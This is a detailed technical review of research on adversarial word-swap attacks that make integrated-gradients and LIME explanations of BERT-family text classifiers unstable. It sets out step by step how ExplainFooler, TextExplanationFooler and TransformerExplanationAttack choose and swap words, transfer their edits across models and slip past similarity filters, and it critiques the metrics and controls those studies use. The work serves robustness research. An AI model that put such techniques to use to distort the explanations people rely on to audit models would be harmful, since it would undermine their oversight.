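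The attributions do not guide this search, because the deletion ranking fixes the order of the words in advance. In the released code, QData's *TextAttack-Fragile-Interpretations* (2021), one script generates all the candidate texts, a second computes their attributions, and a third compares them. ExplainFooler thus selects the most extreme candidate from a pool that already exists. This is consistent with a printed example in which a review calls a film "charming". The version with one swap replaces that word with "alluring" and the version with two swaps replaces it with "beautifull", so the search did not build the second version on the first.

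The random control picks a candidate without regard to its attributions. This candidate has the same share of swapped words as the searched one and has passed the same filters, so comparing the two is a fair test of the selection step. But all the candidates come from one procedure, so the control presumably swaps the same highly ranked words. It therefore shows the effect of replacing an important word with an arbitrary neighbour, which may change the attribution map more than replacing a word chosen at random.

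### Two measures of difference

Sinha and colleagues ran the selection with two different objectives. The first is the L2 distance: subtract one list of scores from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The second, which they call the location of mass, treats the attributions as weights placed along the sentence and finds their centre. Number the words from 0 and write iₜ for the attribution of word t. Then

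LOM = Σₜ (t × iₜ) / Σₜ iₜ

and the attack maximises the absolute difference between the two centres. For three words with scores (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), the centre is (0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.2) / 1.0 = 1.1. If a swap changes the scores to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the centre moves to 0.8, a difference of 0.3. The L2 distance between the same two maps is 0.65.

The idea comes from Ghorbani and colleagues' work on images, where the explanation has clearly changed if the highlighted area shifts from an animal to the background. Position means much less in a sentence. If the scores had instead changed from (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) to (0.0, 0.6, 0.4), the centre would again have moved by 0.3, to 1.4, but the ranking of the words would have stayed the same. In the first case, the swap reversed the ranking completely. The measure also misses large changes that leave the centre in place, such as a change from (0.5, 0,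 0.5) to (0, 1, 0).

A worse problem is that IG's attributions can be negative, so the denominator can come close to zero. With scores of (0.5, −0.4, 0), the sum is 0.1 and the centre is −4, well outside the sentence. Lowering the second score to −0.45 moves the centre to −9, although the L2 distance is only 0.05. By completeness, the denominator is small whenever the model's output for the text is close to its output for blank input, and an attack that searches for the largest shift will tend to select such cases.

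The results support these doubts. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, selecting words by location of mass lowered the rank correlation to 0.78 when fewer than 10% of the words changed, compared with 0.80 for random selection. When 10 to 20% changed, random selection lowered it slightly more (0.64, compared with 0.65). Location of mass did better elsewhere, and on news articles with RoBERTa it beat the L2 distance.

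Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, later tried both objectives in attacks on LIME. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the location-of-mass search moved the top words less than random swaps did, while the L2 search moved them more. They explain that a few edits often shifted the centre a long way without changing how the words ranked. The location-of-mass search also left the texts closer to the originals, so it probably made fewer edits than the random control, which may partly explain its poor results.

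### Models, data and subword scores

The study grew out of Sinha's April 2021 master's thesis, which tested DistilBERT and RoBERTa-base. The paper adds a version of BERT-base trained to resist TextFooler. For this adversarial training, the researchers ran TextFooler on training texts (all of them for SST-2, 10,000 each for the other datasets) and trained BERT on the altered texts.

The ExplainFooler tests attacked the first 500 sentences of the SST-2 validation set, 500 articles from AG News (news items in four topic classes), and IMDB film reviews. The paper mentions both 100 and 500 IMDB reviews. The tests excluded sentences of two words or fewer. IG used a baseline of padding tokens and ran for 50 steps, which is normally enough.

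A replacement word often has a different number of subword tokens from the original, so the researchers had to combine each word's token scores before comparing maps. They tried averaging but chose the absolute maximum, which is the score furthest from zero with its sign kept, because scores with opposite signs cancel out in an average. If a word's two tokens score 0.5 and −0.4, the average is 0.05, which suggests that the word hardly matters, while the absolute maximum is 0.5.

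Under this rule, a small change in the pieces' scores can flip the sign of the word's score. If the two pieces score 0.30 and −0.31, the word gets −0.31. If each piece's score rises by 0.01, to 0.31 and −0.30, the word gets +0.31 and can move from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The sum of the pieces would have moved only from −0.01 to 0.01. Taking the absolute maximum also breaks completeness, as averaging does. The paper doesn't show how often such jumps occurred, and they would affect the control as well as the attack, since random swaps split words too.

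### How much the search adds

The table shows average rank correlations between the IG maps before and after the swaps on SST-2. An unchanged map would have a correlation of 1, so the column for any swap is 1 minus the random value. The last column shows the further drop from using the L2 distance to select swaps.

| Model | Words changed | Random swaps | L2 search | Lost to any swap | Lost to the search |
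|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | under 10% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| RoBERTa | under 10% | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Adversarially trained BERT | under 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| DistilBERT | 40–50% | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| RoBERTa | 40–50% | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Adversarially trained BERT | 40–50% | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.22 |

The abstract's main finding is that rank correlation drops by over 20% when fewer than 10% of the words change. On SST-2, random swaps alone lower it by 19 to 27%, so the finding mostly reflects how IG maps respond to any replacement of an important word, and only partly what an adversary can achieve. As more words change, the drop from random swaps grows quickly, while the extra drop from searching for swaps stays about the same or shrinks.

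On longer texts, the search adds little over random swaps for two of the three models. With under 10% of the words changed, the L2 search lowered the correlation more than random swaps did, by 0.05 for DistilBERT and 0.09 for RoBERTa on AG News, and by 0.02 and 0.05 on IMDB. For the adversarially trained BERT, the extra drop was 0.25 on AG News and 0.10 on IMDB. The tables give averages without error margins, so the smallest of these differences may be noise.

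The same percentage also means very different numbers of edits across datasets. *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (Tang, Chen and Ji, 2022) reports average lengths of 19 words for SST-2 and 268 for IMDB, so under 10% means one swap in a typical SST-2 sentence but anything from one to 26 in a typical IMDB review. Sentences of fewer than ten words can't appear in the lowest band, because one swap already exceeds 10%. Part of the decline from band to band could therefore come from the bands containing different sentences.

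### What a reader of the map would notice

Rank correlation gives every word's position the same weight, even among words that barely matter. If the scores are (0.90, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) before a swap and (0.90, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03) after it, the Spearman correlation is only 0.2, but the coloured text would look the same, with one strong word and three faint ones. Many words in a review sentence have similarly low scores, which may be why even a single random swap lowers the correlation by about 0.2.

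The study's second measure, the overlap in the top half of the words by absolute score, changed much less. With under 10% of the words changed on SST-2, it was 0.75 to 0.77 after the L2 search and 0.79 to 0.81 after random swaps. In a 20-word sentence, the search would push about two and a half of the top ten words out of the top half, and random swaps would push out about two, a difference of roughly half a word. The published abstract also claims a 20% drop in this overlap, but here too random swaps alone come close to producing that drop.

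Two unrelated rankings would share half of their top halves by chance, so this overlap normally ranges from 0.5 to 1 rather than from 0 to 1. When 40 to 50% of the words had changed, the overlap on SST-2 was 0.59 to 0.63 with the L2 search and 0.62 to 0.65 with random swaps, both not far above chance. Sinha and colleagues don't report whether the highest-scoring word stayed the same, which is probably what most people look at first.

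The preprint's LIME tables for rank correlation and top-half overlap on SST-2 contain identical numbers in all 45 cells. At least one table must be wrong, so anyone citing either should first check the version published at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2021. The numbers are more likely rank correlations, because several are below 0.3, which would be strangely low for an overlap.

One set of IG results is somewhat doubtful for the same reason. For the adversarially trained BERT on AG News, the reported top-half overlap falls to 0.19, far below chance. Either the selected swaps systematically pushed the most important words into the bottom half, or that table also contains an error. The IG results on SST-2 show no such anomaly.

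### The adversarially trained model

Sinha and colleagues chose their three models partly to find out whether fragile explanations come from the model or from the explanation method. The adversarially retrained BERT had the least stable attributions on all three datasets when under 10% of the words changed, both with the L2 search and with random swaps. This suggests that adversarial training, which should help a model keep its label when words change, does not also make its attributions steadier.

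The experiment can't show whether adversarial training makes explanations worse, because Sinha and colleagues report no results for an ordinary BERT-base. The adversarially trained model differs from DistilBERT in size and from RoBERTa in its original training, and either difference could affect the attributions. Running the same attack on BERT-base before and after adversarial training would isolate the effect of the training.

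Even if the effect is real, it would not necessarily be evidence against IG. A model trained on swapped words may learn to rely on the rest of the sentence when a replacement is odd, and an accurate map would then change too. The results show only that a model can be comparatively hard to fool while its IG maps change a great deal.

### Awkward replacements and falling confidence

The swaps made the texts much less fluent. With the L2 selection, average perplexity under GPT-2 rose from 131 to between 238 and 287 on SST-2, depending on the model, and from 76 to between 195 and 241 on AG News. Sinha and colleagues point out that the selected texts were more fluent than the average candidate, which had a perplexity of 273 to 389 on SST-2, but that is easy to achieve because the candidates include many poor sentences. If the random picks were about as awkward as the average candidate, awkwardness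 would account for some of their effect on the maps, and the table above would understate what the search adds.

ExplainFooler's word swaps can change a sentence's meaning considerably. In one printed example, "It's a charming and often affecting journey" becomes "it's a beautifull and often afflicted rook". DistilBERT still classifies the sentence as positive, but the probability it assigns to that label falls from 1.00 to 0.72. The swaps replace "affecting", a word of praise, with something close to its opposite, and "journey" with the name of a bird or chess piece. No human raters judged the swaps, so it is unclear how many of the measured changes come from sentences a reader would accept as paraphrases.

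DistilBERT's average confidence on SST-2 fell from 0.97 with no swaps to 0.95 with one and 0.82 with four. A prediction attack would keep swapping words until the label flipped, and some of ExplainFooler's texts are just short of that point.

The sentence "a sometimes tedious film", which DistilBERT labels negative, shows both the problem and its limits:

| Text | Confidence | Shift in location of mass |
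|---|---|---|
| a sometimes tedious film | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| a sometimes exasperating film | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| a sometimes exasperating flick | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| a occasionally exasperating flick | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The first swap is much better evidence of an unstable map than the third, even though the third produces the more dramatic picture. The first swap accounts for 0.82 of the total shift of 0.95, and it hardly changed the model's confidence. It also kept the meaning close, since "exasperating" and "tedious" are both complaints, though a film can be one without the other. By the last line the model is close to undecided, and there is little reason to expect the explanation of a near-even guess to match that of a confident judgement.

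RoBERTa's results support a similar argument on a larger scale. Its average confidence stayed at 0.98 from zero to four swaps, yet a single swap disturbed its maps on SST-2 about as much as DistilBERT's, so falling confidence can't explain the disturbance. However, the reported average is exactly 0.98 in all fifteen cells, across three datasets and every number of swaps, and figures this uniform are worth checking. A comparison that matched searched and random swaps for both confidence and number of edits would be more convincing than either set of averages.

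### Editing the words that matter most

Burger, Chen and Le raise two objections to the design. The first is that Sinha and colleagues gave LIME 500 random samples per explanation, too few to keep its run-to-run variation small. The second, which also applies to IG, is that ExplainFooler starts with the words that matter most to the prediction, and replacing those words naturally changes the explanation. A follow-up, *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024), repeats the concern that the design may have led to an underestimate of stability.

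Their own attack, XAIFooler, leaves LIME's top-ranked words alone and replaces others. In one example, the text describes a patient's symptoms and the model predicts peptic ulcers. Changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" (from "joint pain") from third place in the explanation to eleventh. The prediction stayed the same and "joint" was still in the text, so a missing word can't explain the drop. This makes it stronger evidence than a map that changes because the word "tedious" was replaced.

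Burger, Chen and Le also separate the effect of choosing which words to edit from the effect of choosing their replacements, which ExplainFooler's control does not do. They measured how far the top words moved in LIME's ranking, averaged over all their models and datasets. Random words with random replacements scored 3.51. Searching for the replacements raised this to 4.63, and ordering the words by their effect on the prediction raised it to 6.11, so the choice of words added somewhat more than the choice of replacements in that experiment. ExplainFooler's attack and control both seem to use the deletion ranking, so its figures for the search reflect only the choice of replacement. An attacker's total advantage over truly random edits may therefore be larger.

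Even a perfect control could not show whether the changed maps were wrong, because the swaps may have led the model to rely on different words. Ju and colleagues later raised this objection to the experiment. Chen and Ji, two of ExplainFooler's creators, studied the question with Tang in 2022. Instead of editing the text, they added random noise to either the model's output probabilities or its word embeddings and recomputed the explanations. Noise in the output probabilities barely changed the explanations, but noise in the embeddings changed them substantially. The researchers concluded that the model was the more likely source of the instability.

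The noise test covered LIME and two methods based on Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among players in a game. All three work from the model's outputs, whereas IG works from gradients, so adding noise to the final probabilities would not test it in the same way. The test is also fairly easy for these three methods to pass, because a linear fit over many samples averages out independent errors. An explanation method could pass it and still respond badly to a change in the words.

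## TextExplanationFooler and TransformerExplanationAttack, two attacks that see only outputs and explanations

Burger, Chen and Le objected that ExplainFooler edits the words that matter most to the prediction. Ivankay and colleagues had already tested how much the choice of words contributes, using TextExplanationFooler, an attack they presented at ICLR in spring 2022. The attack changed saliency maps almost as much when it went through the words in random order, but it did little better than a fully random attack when it chose the replacements at random.

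Their second attack, TransformerExplanationAttack, appeared in December 2022 and takes its replacements from a masked language model. Both are black-box attacks, meaning they use only the model's outputs and saliency maps, not its weights or gradients. Both changed the maps a great deal, but most of the edits printed in the two papers also change the meaning of the text, which the automatic similarity scores barely reflect.

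### How TextExplanationFooler works

The attack measures how far a map has moved by

d = (1 − r) / 2

where r is the Pearson correlation between the attributions before and after the edit. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated maps, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The steps are:

1. Blank out each word in turn, recompute the map and rank the words by d.
2. Take the highest-ranked word, skipping stop words, and look up its 15 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings.
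3. Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech or that change the predicted label.
4. Compute the map for each remaining neighbour and keep the one with the largest d, provided that it moves the map further than the earlier swaps did.
5. Go on to the next word until the share of changed words reaches a set limit, at most 40% in the experiments.

The printed pseudocode, presumably by mistake, adds 1 to the share of changed words instead of to their number, which would end the attack after one word.

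ExplainFooler ranks words by their effect on the prediction, while TextExplanationFooler ranks them by their effect on the attribution map and builds each swap on the previous ones. TextExplanationFooler sets no minimum for sentence similarity, which Ivankay and colleagues measured after the attack with the Universal Sentence Encoder.

To blank a word, the attack sets its embedding to zero, which is also the IG baseline in these experiments. The blanked word's embedding therefore doesn't change along IG's path, and its attribution becomes exactly zero. As a result, words with large attributions tend to be near the top of the ranking.

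The attack takes a lot of computation. To change ten words in a 100-word text, it needs up to 250 maps, 100 for the ranking and 15 for each changed word. At 50 IG steps per map, that is up to 12,500 gradient computations.

### Five datasets and six classifiers

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Average length | Accuracy of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Short film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 22 | 73.0–87.7% |
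| AG News | News items by topic | 4 | 45 | 89.7–94.2% |
| Yelp | Reviews by star rating | 5 | 159 | 49.0–67.6% |
| IMDB | Long film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 270 | 82.0–93.7% |
| Fake News | Articles, reliable or unreliable | 2 | 919 | 98.9–100% |

Ivankay and colleagues trained six classifiers on these datasets. Three are older types: a convolutional network (CNN), which processes short runs of words; an LSTM, which processes a text one word at a time; and an LSTM with an attention layer. The other three, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, are transformers, the type of network most language models now use. Each transformer has more than 100 million parameters, while the LSTM for the short film reviews has only 10,458, not counting its fixed word vectors.

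The experiments attacked IG and the plain gradient on all six classifiers. On the four classifiers with attention, they also attacked the attention weights, which set how much information the network takes from each word. That makes 16 combinations of classifier and explanation method for each dataset.

TextExplanationFooler's random baseline puts the words in random order and picks any neighbour that passes the part-of-speech and stop-word filters. ExplainFooler's control seems to have kept the ranking and randomised only the replacements. The gap between TextExplanationFooler and its baseline therefore includes the effect of choosing which words to replace.

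TextExplanationFooler beat the baseline on every dataset, classifier and explanation method. Its search maximises the change in Pearson correlation, which should favour it on that measure, but it also beat the baseline on Spearman correlation, Kendall correlation and the overlap of the top 10%, 30% and 50% of the words. For IG and the plain gradient, no classifier was significantly more stable than the others, so the transformers' extra size brought no clear benefit. The transformers' attention weights seemed more stable, although they changed more in BERT's later layers than in its early ones.

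### Choosing the words and choosing the replacements

To find out which step does the work, Ivankay and colleagues randomised one at a time:

| Version | Order of the words | Replacement | Change in the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextExplanationFooler | Ranked | Searched | Largest |
| Random order | Random | Searched | Slightly smaller |
| Random synonym | Ranked | Random | Slightly above the baseline |
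| Random baseline | Random | Random | Smallest |

The main paper shows this comparison for attention weights on AG News and for IG on the short film reviews. The IG case uses the LSTM, which has about 10,000 parameters, so it is uncertain how well the result carries over to IG on a transformer.

The ranking helped less as the attack changed more words, especially in short texts. In a 22-word review, a limit of 40% allows about eight swaps, so even choosing words at random will probably change some of the influential ones.

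In Burger, Chen and Le's attack on LIME, by contrast, choosing the words added somewhat more than choosing the replacements. Step 4 above may partly explain the difference. TextExplanationFooler rejects any swap that doesn't move the map further, and a rejected swap doesn't count towards the limit. Even with a random order, the attack uses its swaps on words whose replacement has an effect, so the search for replacements also selects the words to some extent. The comparison therefore shows that the attack can do without an explicit ranking, but not that it works just as well when it leaves the important words alone.

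The heavy dependence on the replacement also raises the question of whether the replacements are true synonyms. Chiang and Lee found so few synonyms among a word's nearest neighbours that a set of 15 probably contains at most one. The search picks the neighbour that changes the map most, and a word with a different meaning will often change it more than a true synonym would. The random-synonym version draws on the same poor candidates but doesn't favour the most disruptive one. Repeating the comparison with hand-checked synonyms would show how much of the search's advantage remains when every candidate keeps the meaning.

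### Unseen models and ready-made replacement lists

An outside attacker may not know which model or explanation method a system uses. Ivankay and colleagues therefore computed edits against one combination of the two and tested them on another. In one test, they applied edits meant to disrupt BERT's attention weights to a CNN explained by IG. Transferred edits changed the maps more than random edits did. With about 10% of the words changed, some lowered the average correlation by roughly 0.4 more than the random baseline, but they were much less effective than a direct attack on the target.

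Transfer is also indirect evidence about why the explanations change. A swap that exploited a numerical quirk of IG in one network would be unlikely to affect a different method on a different network. Edits that work across both more likely change something that all the models respond to, such as a word's meaning or how unusual it is in context.

Another version of the attack uses lists prepared in advance. Ivankay and colleagues split each test set in half and ran TextExplanationFooler on one half, against all the models and explanation methods. They recorded the most common replacement for each word the attack changed, and sorted the words by how often it had changed them. For each text in the other half, they went down the list and swapped every listed word they found until they reached the limit. These swaps lowered the correlations more than random swaps did and required no queries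 to the model.

The paper's conclusion describes the lists as effective even without earlier attacks on the target model. But the lists drew on attacks against all the models, apparently including those in the test, so the experiment shows that the edits carry over to new texts but doesn't show that they work on an unknown model. This version also never queries the model, so it can't check that the label stays the same. The paper doesn't report whether the averages include texts whose label changed.

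The lists show which swaps the search tends to select. In IMDB reviews, the attack replaced "movie" about 430,000 times across all models and methods, most often with "cinematographic". "Film" would have been the natural choice, and the part-of-speech filter should have blocked "cinematographic" because it is an adjective. "Great" became "whopping" and "bad" became "wicked". In the news items, "reuters" became "goldman", "new" became "nouvelle" and "oil" became "tar". Good swaps such as "victory" for "triumph" and "glows" for "shines" appear much further down the lists, partly because the original words are rarer.

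### Replacements from a masked language model

According to *Estimating and Improving the Robustness of Attributions in Text*, an EPFL thesis that covers both attacks as well as later work on training more stable classifiers, the first results showed the need for a measure that also accounts for how much the text has changed. The TransformerExplanationAttack paper adds that TextExplanationFooler's swaps often don't fit their context, which makes them easy to spot.

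TransformerExplanationAttack keeps TextExplanationFooler's ranking and search but gets its 15 candidates per word from DistilBERT, a masked language model. Querying the model separately for each word is slow, so the attack masks several words at once. In a 100-word text with a limit of 15 swaps, masking five words at a time takes three queries instead of 15. The attack took about twice as long as TextExplanationFooler when it used the full BERT and masked one word at a time, but about the same time with DistilBERT and batches.

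Masking several words at once also removes context, because DistilBERT predicts each word without the other masked words in its input. The printed algorithm doesn't filter replacements by part of speech, although the context usually favours words of the right type.

### The robustness constant k

The second paper scores an attack by dividing the change in the map by the change in the text:

k(s) = max d[A(s̃), A(s)] / dₛ(s̃, s)

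Here s is the original text, s̃ is an edited version with the same predicted label, and A gives the attributions. The numerator is the distance d defined above, and dₛ is the distance between the two texts. Ivankay and colleagues base the score on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function's output can change relative to its input. A high k means that a small edit changes the attributions a lot, so the explanation is less robust. A dataset's score is the average over its texts.

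To measure the distance between texts, they use the cosine similarity of the two sentence vectors, from either the Universal Sentence Encoder or a newer encoder called MiniLM:

dₛ = 1 − (cos + 1) / 2 = (1 − cos) / 2

One printed example is a news item about Intel's new wi-fi chips. TextExplanationFooler's edit brought the correlation between the maps to 0.28, so the numerator is (1 − 0.28) / 2 = 0.36. The printed similarity is 0.91. By the formula, the text distance is 0.09 / 2 = 0.045 and k is 8. But the paper prints k = 4, which is 0.36 / 0.09. The other five examples fit the same pattern, allowing for rounding:

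| Edited text | Attack | Correlation | Similarity | Printed k | k with 1 − similarity | k with the halved distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "newspaper the delete key" | TextExplanationFooler | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| "hit the delete key" | TransformerExplanationAttack | −0.05 | 0.98 | 30 | 26 | 53 |
| "hoodwink at the zou" | TextExplanationFooler | 0.22 | 0.90 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
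| "ben vs. the steelers" | TransformerExplanationAttack | 0.02 | 0.97 | 14.9 | 16.3 | 32.7 |
| "nouveau wi-fi chips" | TextExplanationFooler | 0.28 | 0.91 | 4 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| "wireless wi-fi chips" | TransformerExplanationAttack | 0.27 | 0.98 | 20 | 18.3 | 36.5 |

The mismatch may have arisen because the calculation left out the halving, which would change every k by the same factor and so not affect comparisons between the attacks. Alternatively, the printed similarities may already be rescaled as (cos + 1) / 2. The k values would then agree with the formula, but the actual cosine similarity of "newspaper the delete key" to the original would be only 0.6.

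When the edited text is very similar to the original, small differences in similarity change k a lot. For "hit the delete key", a similarity of 0.99 instead of 0.98 would double k. The two Intel edits changed the maps by almost the same amount, and their k values of 4 and 20 differ only because the encoder gave one text a higher similarity to the original. A few texts with very high similarity can therefore dominate a dataset's average k.

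The paper describes the attack as finding the edit with the highest k, but its algorithm keeps the swap that changes the map most, regardless of the effect on text distance. A search that maximised k directly might therefore find higher values than those reported.

### Gains over the first attack

To compare the attacks, Ivankay and colleagues plotted k against the share of changed words and measured the area under the curve. For almost all combinations of dataset, model and explanation method, TransformerExplanationAttack's area was 30% to 150% larger than TextExplanationFooler's. The gain was mostly 30% to 50% with the sentence encoders and 50% to 150% with a third text distance, the relative increase in perplexity under GPT-2.

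The larger gain on perplexity is unsurprising, because DistilBERT proposes words that are likely in their context, which keeps perplexity low. However, if an edit makes a text more fluent than the original, its perplexity falls, and both the distance and k become negative. If the perplexity hardly changes, k becomes enormous. The formula has no rule for these cases, which will occur more often with an attack that uses a language model than with one that uses word-vector neighbours.

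The new attack also changed the maps more than the old one did, and its edits scored at least as high on the encoders' measure of similarity to the original. But the comparison doesn't include a version that picks at random from DistilBERT's suggestions, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the search and how much would come from any swap of this kind.

### What the printed edits did to the meaning

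Of the eight edited texts that the two papers print as examples, only "hit the delete key" is a clean paraphrase.

In the first paper, TextExplanationFooler changed "romanians pitch rumsfeld on base location" to "romanians pitch clinton on base places". The article describes an appeal to Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, and the edit makes it about a different politician. The correlation between the IG maps fell to −0.07, and the paper gives no similarity score for the pair. The label "World" still fits, but the classifier may have learned different associations for the two names, in which case a faithful explanation should change too.

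The original headline, "ben vs. the streak", sets Pittsburgh quarterback Ben Roethlisberger against the New England Patriots' run of 21 wins. TransformerExplanationAttack changed "streak" to "steelers". The new word fits a football story well, as expected from a masked language model, but the headline now has Roethlisberger playing against his own team, even though the similarity score is 0.97.

One negative film review reads, in full, "Press the delete key". TextExplanationFooler changed it to "newspaper the delete key", which is nonsense but still has a score of 0.80. Counter-fitted embeddings give "press" a single vector for all its senses, so its neighbours can include words for the news media even when it means pushing a button.

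TransformerExplanationAttack's version, "hit the delete key", is the best evidence of an unstable map in either paper. It means the same as the original, and the probability of the negative label fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, while the correlation between the maps fell to −0.05. But this is a single four-word example, so a change in one or two scores can determine the correlation. "Hit" can also mean a success, particularly in film reviews, and the classifier may have responded to that association. The paper doesn't name the classifier or the explanation method behind this example, so it may not involve IG.

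### Why similarity scores miss changes of meaning

Ivankay and colleagues report that texts edited by TextExplanationFooler kept a similarity score above 0.7 with the originals in most cases. They conclude from this and the unchanged labels that the explanations lack faithfulness. This assumes that a score of 0.7 means the edited text says much the same as the original, but Chiang and Lee showed that it doesn't. When they replaced up to ten words in AG News texts with random common words, the Universal Sentence Encoder's similarity score still stayed above roughly 0.80. Antonym swaps scored about the same as synonym swaps.

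The other automatic checks also miss errors. Chiang and Lee tested how well the similarity of counter-fitted word vectors separates synonyms with the right sense from other candidates, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similarity scored 0.98 at separating them from antonyms but only 0.63 at separating them from synonyms of another sense of the word, the kind of error that turned "press" into "newspaper". Chiang and Lee also tested LanguageTool, the grammar checker that the second paper uses to count new errors. When they put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors.

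Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, offers a possible reason for the high scores, arguing that cosine similarity mostly tracks how much of the wording has changed. Reversing a sentence's meaning often takes only one word, while a paraphrase that preserves the meaning may replace nearly all of them. In one example, changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in a safety instruction left a similarity of 0.96. A filter used in a working software system to catch changed instructions missed all 56 of the harmful edits Frias tried. Explanation attacks deliberately change few words, so they tend to get high scores whether or not the meaning is preserved.

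Encoders still capture some meaning. Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, and the two best of nine encoder set-ups usually distinguished them. His test sets are small, with ten pairs of each kind per task. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri, 2026) compared the effect of inserting "not" with that of inserting "a" or "the", in Dutch and English. A Dutch BERT model separated the two kinds of edit almost completely on short descriptions of job skills, while vectors from FastText, an older method, changed less when "not" was inserted than when an article was.

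The delete-key review shows the same thing on a small scale. Both attacks changed one word out of four, and the encoder rated "hit" (0.98) well above "newspaper" (0.80). Scores can therefore help rank edits of the same sentence. A fixed threshold is much less useful, since a threshold of 0.9 would reject "newspaper" but accept "steelers". Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, found that even a strict threshold is not enough. They examined an attack on predictions that also takes its candidates from BERT and requires a similarity of at least 0.936. Human raters judged that only 3% of its swaps kept the meaning.

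The encoder also inflates k when it misses a change in meaning. The "steelers" edit gets a k of 14.9 because the encoder scores the two texts as nearly identical. If the similarity score were 0.5, reflecting the changed story, the same change in the map would give a k of about 1.

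## A comparison of integrated gradients with four other explanation methods

Instability is a stronger argument against IG if other methods give steadier maps for the same model. *Can We Really Trust Explanations?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested five explanation methods with the same attack procedure and ranked IG second for stability. After one word swap in sentences from SST-2, the rank correlation between the old and new maps for BERT averaged 0.80 for LIME, 0.71 for IG, 0.64 for leave-one-out, 0.55 for SmoothGrad and 0.48 for the plain gradient. The order was nearly the same in the paper's other tests, but the gaps were much smaller with an older type of classifier. Other researchers' tests of faithfulness give a different order.

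### Five methods and one attack

The four methods besides IG work as follows:

- LIME usually makes its altered copies of the text by deleting words. The attributions are the weights of the linear model that it fits to the classifier's outputs.
- Leave-one-out is a simple deletion test that scores a word by the fall in the predicted label's probability.
- For the plain gradient, Yang and colleagues multiply the slope at the input by the word's embedding.
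- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the embeddings, computes the plain-gradient score, and averages the results over many repetitions.

Like this version of the plain gradient, IG multiplies each embedding by a slope, because its baseline here is all-zero embeddings. Going by the printed formulas, the only difference is that IG averages the slope along the path from the baseline to the input instead of taking it at the input. With this change, the correlation rises from 0.48 to 0.71.

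The attack replaces each word in turn with a zero and measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls. It then edits words in decreasing order of this fall. Leave-one-out scores words with the same formula, so the attack starts with the word that leave-one-out ranks highest.

The attack takes its replacements from OpenHowNet, which breaks words down into sememes, the smallest units of meaning. "Writer", for example, has the sememes "human", "compile" and "literature". The attack searches for words that share all three and finds "poet" and "author". "Author" is a fair synonym, but a poet is only one kind of writer, so shared sememes don't guarantee the same meaning.

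For each candidate, the attack computes

score = d(e, e′) × (1 − c)

where d is the difference between the old and new explanations, and c is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it did not. A swap that flips the label therefore scores zero. The paper offers two choices for d: the number of words whose rank changed, and the number of words that the two top-k lists share. The second is a measure of similarity, so maximising it as printed would select the swap that disturbs the explanation least. This is probably a slip, since the paper's later success rule correctly requires a small overlap. The paper doesn't state which choice of d produced its main results.

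### The ranking depends on the classifier

Yang and colleagues attacked BERT-base and a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads text in both directions. They sampled 500 correctly classified texts of 10 to 100 words. The table shows the average Spearman correlations after one swap.

| Method | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, IMDB | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| IG | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
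| Leave-one-out | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Plain gradient | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

On SST-2, the best and worst methods differ by 0.32 with BERT but only 0.06 with the BiLSTM. The paper gives no error margins, so some of the BiLSTM differences may be noise. The plain gradient looks very unstable on BERT but fairly stable on the BiLSTM, so a stability score depends on both the method and the model.

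Yang and colleagues conclude that perturbation-based methods (LIME and leave-one-out) are more stable than gradient-based ones. The group averages support this (0.72 and 0.58 on SST-2 with BERT), but LIME raises the first average and the two weaker gradient methods lower the second. IG has a higher Spearman correlation than leave-one-out in 11 of the paper's 12 main comparisons, which cover one to three swaps, and ties in the other. The group claim would therefore mislead someone choosing between those two methods.

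Dividing the methods by the size of the input changes they consider fits the numbers better. LIME, IG and leave-one-out all take account of large changes, such as removing a word or going from the baseline to the text. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad use slopes at or around the input, and a slope can change sharply over a short distance even where the output hardly changes. The gap between IG and the plain gradient is consistent with this explanation, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

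### Why longer texts look more stable

IG's correlation with BERT rises from 0.71 on SST-2 to 0.91 on IMDB. Text length is a likely reason, partly because of how Spearman correlation works. Suppose a swap sends the top word to the bottom of the ranking, so that each of the other words moves up one place. In a text of n words, the correlation is then

1 − 6 / (n + 1)

which is 0.71 for 20 words and 0.93 for 80. The reader loses the most important word in both cases, but the longer text gets a much better score.

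The share of words whose rank changed doesn't increase with text length in this way. In the example it is 100% for both texts, and in the experiment it was almost the same for IG on SST-2 (86.8%) and IMDB (85.5%). Its weakness is that it counts a move of one place the same as a move of fifty.

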